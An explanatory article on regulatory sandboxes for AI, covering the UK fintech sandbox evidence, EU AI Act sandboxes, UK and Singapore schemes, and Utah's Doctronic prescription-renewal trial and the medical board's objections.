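# Regulatory sandboxes for artificial intelligence

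## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why do supporters want one for AI?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a company tests a product under a public authority's supervision, with advice, legal relief or both. In programming, a sandbox is an isolated space where faulty code can do no damage. A regulatory sandbox is less isolated, because many of the trials involve real customers.

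The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first scheme called a regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applications in June 2016, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Most participants (the companies an authority admits) were start-ups and smaller firms in fintech, which builds financial products on new technology. Other regulators quickly copied the idea. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covers 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a law professor's critical review of the model's first decade, cites a count of about 100 across all fields by 2023.

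Regulators later began using sandboxes for AI. Data protection authorities in the UK and Norway have run them for AI projects, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join one. Singapore and the US state of Utah also have AI schemes, and Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a sandbox for US federal rules.

### From application to exit

The FCA's scheme follows the usual order, starting with an application in which a company describes its product and its plan for testing it. The FCA then looks for a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers and a real need to test. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a company with a large compliance department or a dedicated supervisor has a weaker claim to a place. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applications, and 41 of those 50 went on to testing.

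Next, the authority and the participant settle how many customers the trial may involve, how long it will last, and how anyone who loses out will get redress. At the FCA, a case officer helps to design the test and guides the participant through the rules (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*). The participant reports regularly during the trial, then files a final report after six months and leaves. It usually goes on to apply for permanent permission, though some participants rework the business or agree with the FCA that they need no permission. In an EU sandbox, the authority also writes an exit report, which records what the participant did and what was learned from the trial.

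Other countries allow trials of two weeks to two years, and the World Bank found that one year is the most common limit. The limit is important because without one, a company could keep operating indefinitely without ever being granted a licence.

### Advice, protection from penalties, and waivers

Sandboxes differ most in what they offer participants, and much of the disagreement about them comes from people using the word "sandbox" for different offers.

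The mildest form of sandbox is an advisory sandbox, in which the authority only explains how existing rules apply to a product and does not change them.

An authority may also promise not to penalize a participant for breaking a rule during the trial, though the rule stays in force. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page describes "no enforcement action" letters of this kind. A letter lasts only as long as the test, covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, and does not limit the participant's liability to consumers.

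A waiver goes further and temporarily releases one participant from a specific rule, while a modification changes the rule for that participant. The FCA can waive or modify some of its own rules, but it cannot waive national law, and a company must still obtain authorisation or registration before carrying on regulated business. Full exemptions from the law are rare anywhere, according to *Learning from Practice* (2025), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's comparison of sandboxes in several countries.

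These offers carry very different risks for the public. Advice leaves a customer with every right they had before. A promise not to punish leaves the customer's legal claims intact but weakens the deterrent behind the rule, and a waiver can remove the duty that protected the customer. Allen treats the mix of guidance and relaxed rules as the defining feature of the sandbox model and aims most of the criticism at the relaxed rules. Much of that criticism doesn't apply to a sandbox that only gives advice, and good results from such a sandbox don't support granting waivers.

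### The argument for AI sandboxes

Supporters argue that old rules often don't fit new products. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor quoted by Allen, gives the AI Act as an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators cannot easily overhaul a statute once they have passed it. Regulators also lack the evidence to write better rules, because developers hold most of the information about how their systems behave and authorities often see a system only after launch.

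Legal uncertainty harms small companies most. A start-up whose software ranks job applicants, for example, may not know how a court would apply discrimination and data protection law to a ranking that its own engineers cannot fully explain. A large competitor can pay for legal opinions and survive a fine, but the start-up may drop the product or fail to find an investor willing to take the risk.

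Supporters argue that a supervised trial gives both sides information they lack. The start-up learns what the regulator expects before it spends money on the wrong design. The regulator sees how the software ranks real applicants while there are still few of them. It can then write, change or repeal rules based on what it saw, which supporters call regulatory learning.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, makes this case for AI and would extend it to online safety and cybersecurity. It wants regulators to act as partners in "collaborative compliance" and to be lenient with participants who act in good faith. It would reserve sandboxes for novel products that are ready for real-world testing and send simpler questions to cheaper services, such as the UK data protection regulator's advice desk, which answers innovators within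 15 working days.

A regulatory sandbox falls between requiring approval before release and deregulation. Where approval is required, a company must satisfy the authority before it sells to anyone, which protects the public from bad products but costs small companies money while they wait. Deregulation removes a rule for everybody, with no supervised trial and no date on which the rule returns. Some critics see sandboxes as deregulation for a favoured few, while Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried in 2018 that a regulator hosting a sandbox would become a gatekeeper and slow innovation.

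The problems supporters cite do not all call for the same remedy, however. Advice will resolve uncertainty about what the law requires. If regulators lack evidence, they need trials and honest reporting, which are possible with every rule in force. A waiver is warranted only when a rule does not fit the technology. Allen argues that regulators can learn about AI without loosening any rules.

### What the fintech record supports

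Because AI sandboxes are new, supporters rely on evidence from the British fintech sandbox. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, published in 2026, says they cite one study in particular, on the money that participants raised. The FCA had already reported that about 90% of the companies that completed testing in the first cohort went on towards a wider launch. But that figure has no comparison group, and companies good enough to be admitted might have launched without the sandbox.

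Cornelli and colleagues, most of them economists at the Bank for International Settlements, tried to deal with this problem in two ways. They first tracked fundraising from 2014 to mid-2019 by 56 participants that entered in five successive cohorts, comparing companies already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. Because the FCA accepted all 56, its selection of strong applicants could not by itself produce a difference. They then matched 54 participants with 158 companies that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, stage of business and the chief executive's gender.

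Both methods gave nearly the same result. Entering the sandbox was associated with an increase of about 15% in capital raised, or some $700,000 for the average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. Since companies raised nothing in most quarters, the 15% reflects both larger rounds and more frequent ones. The gain appeared in the first quarter after entry and faded after about two years. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports better survival and more patenting.

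Young and small companies gained most. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that entry acted as a certificate of quality for investors and lowered the cost of dealing with regulation. If so, much of the benefit came from the FCA's selection and advice, and the result is little evidence that waivers help.

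Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same scheme in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and reached a less favourable conclusion about its participants. They found that participants were larger and more likely to raise money than matched outsiders, but much of the gap existed before entry. Participants averaged about 19 employees before they entered, compared with 11 for the outsiders, and the researchers found no significant improvement afterwards. They also found no significant improvement when they compared participants only with one another.

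This illustrates the selection problem, because an authority that picks promising companies can expect them to do well even if the sandbox doesn't help them. Still, the finding does not refute Cornelli and colleagues. The fundraising sample included only 38 participants and 38 outsiders. The estimated change after entry was a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the quarterly chance of raising money, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is wide enough to include the 3.1-point gain. The two teams also controlled for company characteristics differently. A fundraising benefit is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

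Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups formed in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more companies outside the sandbox raised money after a year. This gives supporters a better reply to the worry that participants merely take capital from their rivals. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the effect was statistically significant in only some of the quarters tested and the data cover about twenty industries.

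None of this measures whether customers were safer. Investors pay for expected profit, and a lender can raise money on a product that overcharges people as easily as on one that serves them well. A funding round also doesn't show that the regulator wrote a better rule. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, and that their results did not prove sandboxes good for society overall. Supporters can fairly answer that such effects take years to appear and are hard to measure, but that answer is weaker now than it was in 2020. Allen looked back over ten years of fintech sandboxes and found that the empirical research still dealt mainly with benefits to the participants.

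Selection also distorts what regulators learn. Allen points out that companies that designed their products to comply with the law don't need a sandbox, and companies that deny the law applies to them won't volunteer. The regulator studies only the companies that remain, and because it picked them, it has a stake in their success. Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms, where regulators kept the special arrangements in place long after the platforms had nominally left. The regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after consumers had suffered serious harm.

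Colombia offers a more encouraging example of the regulatory learning that supporters promise. Its financial regulator has used its sandbox to develop new rules on cybersecurity, cloud computing, payments and QR codes, the World Bank reports. But some officials the World Bank interviewed credited such changes to open contact between regulators and companies, which can happen without a sandbox.

Contact between regulators and firms is also cheaper than a sandbox. The World Bank put the cost of a sandbox at $25,000 to $1 million and found that many policymakers had badly underestimated what they would need. The FCA had nearly 100 staff working on fintech, though not all of them worked on the sandbox. Few regulators can match that. The World Bank warned that a team without enough people or technical skill may put consumers at risk, because it must judge applications, design tests and notice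 when something goes wrong.

Morocco's central bank studied a regulatory sandbox with the World Bank's help and decided against it. It wanted to treat the institutions it supervised alike, it found the results abroad inconclusive, and most of the fintech proposals it had received fitted existing law. For the rest, a successful trial would have solved little, because the company would still have been subject to a banking law that parliament had yet to change when it left the sandbox. The bank opened a one-stop advice service for fintech companies instead.

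## What do the EU, UK and Singapore schemes allow?

The EU's AI Act offers sandbox participants advice and protection from fines, but almost no exemptions from the rules. The British government wants to grant waivers for AI, but the scheme it opened in June 2026 only gives advice. Singapore's sandboxes pair companies with specialist testers and grant no waivers.

### Inside an EU sandbox

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which include some uses in hiring, education and medical devices. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The sandbox comes earlier, while the company is still developing and testing the system.

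The start-up whose software ranks job applicants, for example, would first agree a sandbox plan with its national authority. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter VI*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, defines the plan as a document describing the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. If the trial involves real applicants, the plan must also cover which people and places the trial will include and how the start-up will monitor it. The authority then advises on how to meet the Act's requirements and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend or end the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

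Under Article 57, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces as amended in 2026, authorities may not fine the start-up for breaching the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. It is protected from fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. Job applications are full of personal data, so the start-up would want the data protection authority closely involved. The Act requires that authority to take part whenever a trial uses personal data, which gives the start-up a good chance of qualifying for protection from data protection fines.

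The start-up remains liable for damage to third parties, so a qualified applicant whom the software wrongly screened out could still sue for compensation under whatever liability law applied.

Sandbox participants also get an exception to the data protection rule that generally stops a company from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an unrelated one. According to the European Commission's *Article 59* page, they may reuse such data to develop, train and test a system that serves a substantial public interest. For example, a hospital's old scans could train software that detects tumours. The permitted areas are health, public safety, the environment, energy, transport, critical infrastructure and public services, so commercial hiring software does not qualify.

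The exception has ten conditions. Among them, the participant must need the personal data to meet one of the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate. The participant must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them when it leaves the sandbox. The processing must not lead to any decision that affects the people concerned, so the hospital could not use the trial to choose treatment for the patients whose scans it had reused. The exception therefore suits development work better than live trials.

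### What an exit report is worth

Besides the exit report, the authority gives participants, on request, written proof of the activities they completed successfully. Participants can submit both documents in their conformity assessment. Notified bodies (the organisations that certify products) and the authorities that police products on sale must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

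An exit report carries less legal weight than a certificate. It does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a company gains by following the EU's harmonised technical standards, and an assessor can still find that a product fails to comply after reading a favourable report. But the standards are late, which makes an authority's guidance more useful to companies that have no finished standard to follow.

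Confidentiality rules also limit what outsiders can learn from a sandbox. An authority may publish an exit report only if the participant agrees, and even the Commission needs the participant's agreement to read it. CybeRights, a project hosted by the University of Florence, treats failure cases as among the main things sandboxes should produce, but a company whose trial went badly has good reason to refuse. Authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, that cover incidents and lessons learned. How much outsiders learn from failures will depend largely on how frankly authorities write those reports.

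### Can an EU sandbox relax a rule?

Lawyers and officials disagree about whether sandboxes should relax rules or only help companies comply with them. For the AI Act's own sandboxes, the text favours compliance. Article 57 directs authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, but only within the limits of the law, and gives them no power to waive the Act's requirements. The German Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page likewise describes a process in which authorities examine difficult legal questions so that a system complies with the AI Act and other law before it reaches the market.

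The EU is more permissive about sandboxes in general. On 4 December 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, announced agreement on a recommendation covering sandboxes for all kinds of innovative products. Its common principles say that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the recommendation, governments should set clear terms on eligibility, liability, confidentiality and what happens after the trial, and have procedures for stopping a trial that could cause harm. The recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes and joint guidance on evaluating the results.

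A recommendation does not bind governments, and this one cannot override the AI Act. A member state might lift a national traffic rule so that a company could try a delivery robot, but any AI Act duties on the robot's software would still apply. Divissenko (2026) nevertheless argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation goes beyond administrative coordination and is a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If so, the quality of the evidence from national trials matters. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the proposal itself, according to a Dutch briefing reproduced in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

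### A late start

The AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, written by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, reports an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working scheme. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. In May 2026, still only one of the 27 member states had a working scheme, according to The Regulatory Review.

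Some sources give higher figures. *Unlocking Innovation*, an article on a health management trade site, lists Denmark's sandbox as operational alongside Spain's. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), an overview from an association of privacy professionals, reports that "many" member states have set one up. The sources probably differ in what they count, since a country can run a sandbox for AI projects under data protection law without having the scheme that Article 57 requires.

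The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The start-up with the hiring software will have only four months before its duties begin if its national sandbox opens on the last permitted day. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the detailed rules for sandboxes must give authorities up to three months to decide on an application, so the decision could take up most of that time. The original timetable left even less time, since the sandboxes and the duties for hiring systems were due on the same day.

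The amending regulation also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to open a sandbox at EU level. With some exceptions, it would cover AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its language model. It would also cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Small and medium-sized companies get priority, although few of them train general-purpose models or run very large platforms.

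Spain has the longest record. It began its pilot in 2022, before the Act was law, and opened the sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. In December 2025, the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on that experience. Companies that never entered the sandbox can also use them. The guidelines explain existing rules, but do not show whether the 12 systems became safer or reached customers sooner.

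Other countries have had a chance to practise through pilots. EUSAiR's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes* page describes these as planned for October 2025 to April 2026, when developers and regulators would test real cases against the Act. The AI Office supports the project.

### Will companies shop for the mildest authority?

Critics of the EU's design worry that its 27 authorities will run their schemes differently. Marcelin warns that some will have more money and staff than others, and that developers may choose the least strict. A company could then get lenient guidance in one country and sell its product throughout the EU.

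The European Commission must set common principles for who can enter a sandbox, how trials run and how they end. It published a draft in December 2025. Member states can also run a sandbox jointly or join an existing one, which would help countries with few specialists. Participation in one country's sandbox is to have the same legal effect across the EU.

Equal recognition spares companies from repeating a trial in each country, but it also gives them more reason to choose a lenient authority. The danger is limited because a company with a generous exit report still has to pass its conformity assessment and compensate anyone it harms.

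Other critics think the schemes offer too little to attract companies. A participant gets neither a waiver nor a presumption of compliance in return for showing its product's flaws to an authority that keeps all its powers to intervene. The Act also let companies test hiring software and some other high-risk systems in real conditions without joining a sandbox, and the 2026 amendments extended this to AI in products such as medical devices. Companies that test outside a sandbox give up its protection from fines.

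The reply is that advice is valuable in itself, especially for small companies, which can enter free apart from exceptional costs. The British fintech record gives this some support, since much of the benefit there seems to have come from selection and advice. Experience in the EU is not yet enough to settle either argument. Companies could hardly choose between schemes when only one was open, and a shortage of applicants would be weak evidence until more authorities were ready to take applications.

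### The UK's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a sandbox covering the whole economy, in which companies could deploy AI products that current rules obstruct. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) notes that most British sandboxes are advisory. The proposed sandbox would instead waive or modify particular rules for a limited time, supervise each trial and recommend permanent changes if a trial succeeded. Utah already grants waivers to participants in its own scheme.

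Advice from a regulator is sometimes not enough, as in radiology. British regulations on medical radiation require a registered healthcare professional to take legal responsibility for each exposure and for interpreting the scan. Software can flag a possible abnormality or draft a report, but it cannot lawfully do the job alone, however accurate it becomes. Only a change to the rule would make an autonomous product legal, and DSIT suggests that the Lab could test such a change under supervision.

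DSIT wants "red lines" around rules that no trial could relax, and it intends them to include safety provisions, consumer protections, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. The radiation rules exist to protect patients, so the red lines would rule out one of DSIT's own leading examples unless they were read narrowly, in which case they would protect less than they appear to. Patients would keep their right to compensation, because DSIT says that consumer redress would remain unaffected.

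DSIT's economic case is also weaker than it looks. It expects participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without the sandbox, whereas Cornelli and colleagues estimated a gain of about 15% for the fintech scheme. DSIT also argues that sandboxes with power to modify the law can bring exceptional returns, citing a 40% cut in time to market that it credits to the Financial Conduct Authority's innovation programme. But the FCA cannot waive national law, so the figure is weak evidence for the value of suspending statutes.

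Ministers cannot suspend such rules on their own authority. Under DSIT's outline, Parliament would pass an act letting ministers create each sandbox through secondary legislation that names the rules it may change. A licence would then set the safeguards for each participant. DSIT is also considering a power to make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which usually gets less parliamentary scrutiny than a bill. That would prevent a product from becoming illegal again when its trial ended, but the decision would rely heavily on evidence from a few volunteers.

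The government launched the Lab in June 2026 as an advisory sandbox for legal services, without these powers. It is relying on the Regulating for Growth Bill to supply them. Until Parliament grants them, participants in the Lab have to follow the same rules as their competitors.

### The AI Airlock

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, already runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its second phase includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the notes. The clinician checks the notes before they are added to the patient's record.

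The legal question is when such a tool becomes a medical device. Simple dictation software may need little oversight, but a product that influences diagnosis or treatment may need evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. Tools that perform more complex tasks fall into a higher risk class and face stricter evidence requirements. TORTUS entered the Airlock in class I, the lowest.

The trial also covers model updates. A developer may want to update its model often, while the regulator needs to know that the new version is still safe. DSIT says the aim is to find a pace of change that protects patients without excessive paperwork. It wrote that account while the work was under way and reported no findings, so how well the Airlock works remains unclear from the account.

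### Singapore's testing sandboxes

Singapore's "sandbox" is closer to a shared laboratory. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, launched a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in October 2023. It brought together model developers, companies that use the models and outside testers to work out common ways of evaluating generative AI.

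A second project, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, followed in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had built generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair decided which risks were important for the application, then designed and ran tests for them. They examined the whole application in its intended setting, because a language model that does well on a general benchmark can still fail when a company connects it to its own documents and customers. IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025.

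The published lessons from the pilot are mostly about testing methods. Participants rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Checking only an application's final answer could miss faults at earlier steps, so testers sometimes had to inspect those steps too. Many used one language model to grade another's output, which saved time but needed careful design and human checks. IMDA used this experience to draft a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

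Companies in the pilot kept all their legal duties. Singapore had no general AI statute at the time, so it had no equivalent of the EU's high-risk requirements to waive, and laws such as the data protection act still applied. The authority mainly brought companies and testers together, which makes the scheme a borderline case of a regulatory sandbox. It has produced practical guidance quickly, but only from companies that volunteered for testing.

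## What has Utah's learning laboratory tested and found?

Utah already grants the kind of waivers that the British government wants for its AI Growth Lab. Utah's best-documented trial lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions. Doctronic's own physicians usually agreed with the software in the first five months, but that doesn't show it would be safe without a physician checking each renewal.

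Utah's learning laboratory dates from March 2024, when the state legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149). The Act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) within the state's Department of Commerce, and the Office runs the laboratory. The laboratory studies AI, lets companies try products under temporary legal relief and recommends changes to the law. SB 149 also made companies answerable for what their AI does, so "the AI did it" is no defence to a consumer protection claim, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* puts it.

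Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators risk getting stuck because regulation moves slowly. The state wanted to let companies proceed without waiting years for the government, while still managing the risks to the public.

### What a company signs

A company enters the sandbox through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract with the Office and the agency that enforces the relevant rule. It must show that it has the skill and money to run the trial, a plan for monitoring risks, and a product with "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh" those risks. The last requirement is easy to meet, since almost any applicant can describe a potential benefit.

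The original statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2025), required each agreement to limit the number and types of users and the area of the trial, and to list the safeguards and the relief. Relief can include lower civil fines or a cure period, which gives the company time to fix a breach before any penalty. The company must obey every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify. The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

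The Utah Legislature revised the scheme through HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May. An agreement must still limit how the company uses its product, but it no longer has to cap the number of users or the geographic area. In return, the Office must audit participants regularly. The first term still cannot exceed 12 months, but the Office can now extend it twice instead of once, so a trial can last up to three years, far longer than most fintech sandboxes allow.

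HB 320 also created joint interpretation agreements, in which the company, the Office and the relevant agency settle how an existing law applies to a product. These agreements don't remove any rules, so they work like an advisory sandbox. They suit a company that doesn't know whether it needs a waiver. They expire after the same one to three years, and a company that relied on one could then face the uncertainty again.

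### Seven companies, all in health

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts applications from any industry, but the seven companies known to have signed agreements all work in health. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this concentration partly to how heavily the state regulates clinical care.

ElizaChat's agreement came first, on 2 December 2024, and covered an app that schools can offer to teenagers for their mental health. Therapy requires a state licence, and a chatbot can unintentionally provide it during an ordinary conversation. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct such a lapse and required it to connect the user with a licensed therapist. ElizaChat also had to alert trusted adults to severe cases. Dentacor followed in 2025 with a tool that helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's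 *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

Boyd told Government Technology that ElizaChat shared data with the state during its trial. The trial's first 12 months ended in December 2025. In January 2026, the state announced the Doctronic trial in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which named ElizaChat and Dentacor as partners but gave no results for either.

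Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, have since received permission to renew prescriptions. Legion handles only psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and its software must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Office has also allowed two companies to do more than renew prescriptions. Nolla Health's software may diagnose mild acne and treat it with pre-approved medicines applied to the skin, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. These trials involve more clinical responsibility than renewals, because no clinician has already chosen the treatment.

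### A law on mental health chatbots

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, is the best candidate for an example of regulatory learning. The Office had made these chatbots an early subject of study in July 2024. TechBuzz News reported that Margaret Busse, head of the Department of Commerce, asked at the time which of the chatbots' activities should require a licence and how to protect the intimate information users disclose.

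HB 452, which the legislature passed in March 2025, deals with several of these questions. It restricts what a chatbot may do with personal information and requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) also describes provisions on a supplier's written policy, which must explain how the supplier involves licensed therapists in development and tests the chatbot before and after release. The Office lists HB 452 among the laws it supported, and the bill's two sponsors had also sponsored SB 149.

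So the Office's work very probably influenced the law, though evidence from a supervised trial probably played little part, because ElizaChat had signed its agreement only about three months earlier. Lawmakers could have learned most of what they needed from the Office's research and its conversations with companies, therapists and patients, without relaxing any rule.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

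A patient in Utah who takes a daily blood pressure tablet and has no refills left normally needs a clinician to authorise more. With Doctronic, the patient proves their identity online and photographs the bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problems, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the trial by the law firm Dinsmore.

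The signed contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the software authorise renewals without a professional licence. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to penalise Doctronic for this, or a physician whose name appears on a renewal the software approved. The contract also modifies some telehealth duties. For example, Doctronic need not create a medical record for each patient. Privacy law still applies in full, and patients keep their right to sue.

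Utah could relax only its own rules, so the trial also depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not intervening. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, the Associated Press reported in KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to step in.

The contract lists 192 drugs and combinations. Many are routine, such as statins, contraceptives and vitamins, but the list also includes antidepressants and blood thinners. Doctronic may not renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse. It also may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

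### Three phases of review

Physician review decreases as the trial proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a physician must check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician must check every renewal afterwards. Some news reports describe this second phase as a 10% sample, but that is closer to the third phase, when physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. At 5%, 19 out of 20 patients would receive their medicine without a physician reviewing the decision.

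The Office later made it harder to leave the first phase. Each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance, and the Office must approve the move. Without that change, Doctronic could have qualified to renew blood thinners unsupervised mainly by handling many simpler requests.

The contract lists the rates that Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no required levels. Legion's terms are stricter and require a physician agreement rate above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

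### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. For 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
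| Software recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second agreed with the software | 4 |
| Neither physician agreed on the information available | 2 |
| Software passed the case to a physician, who thought this appropriate | 19 |
| Software passed the case to a physician, who thought this too cautious | 9 |

On this evidence, most of the software's errors were on the side of caution. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the Office called this "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that the company could tune the system to approve more.

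The 97% figure is flattering, however. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, and not the 66 that the first had, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Even 97% would fall short of Legion's 98% if the state measured both companies in the same way.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot a recent diagnosis, the physician might not notice the gap either. The American College of Physicians warned the medical board's chair that a renewal decision may depend on laboratory results, other illnesses and changes in the patient's condition. It objected to any renewal that a physician did not review at the time.

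Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small but did not give the number of cases. A small sample cannot rule out rare, serious harm. If 200 renewals had gone through without a serious incident, for example, the true rate of such incidents could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In the disagreements it reported, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office judged harm to typical users unlikely.

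The Office has begun an independent review, which should be more informative than Doctronic's own figures. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. That is a fair standard for a task on which competent physicians differ, but it doesn't measure patient outcomes.

### The medical board's objection

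On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after the system was live. They also disputed that renewals are routine paperwork, arguing that each one gives a clinician a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a medicine that no longer helps.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before launch. The response added that the board was advisory and should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

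Full physician review was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which medicines would reach patients before a physician had reviewed the case. It also did not explain why the state had left the board out. The state had time to consult the board, since the parties signed the contract in October 2025, more than two months before the January launch.

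The trial continued despite the board's call for a suspension, but its list of medicines changed. On 6 May 2026, a policy memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about several medicines. Flecainide had stayed on the list through the expert review before launch, which supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted the board earlier. The Office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines.

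In the memorandum, the Office also considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show laboratory results or a new diagnosis. The Office conceded that these gaps are most serious in chronic disease, the area Doctronic serves. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free video appointment. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people with the most to gain.

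The Office reasoned in part that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that exclusion was evidently incomplete. The same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic renewed certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

The Office and the board later formed a joint working group, which reviews proposals for clinical trials before the Office approves them. The Office has asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals.

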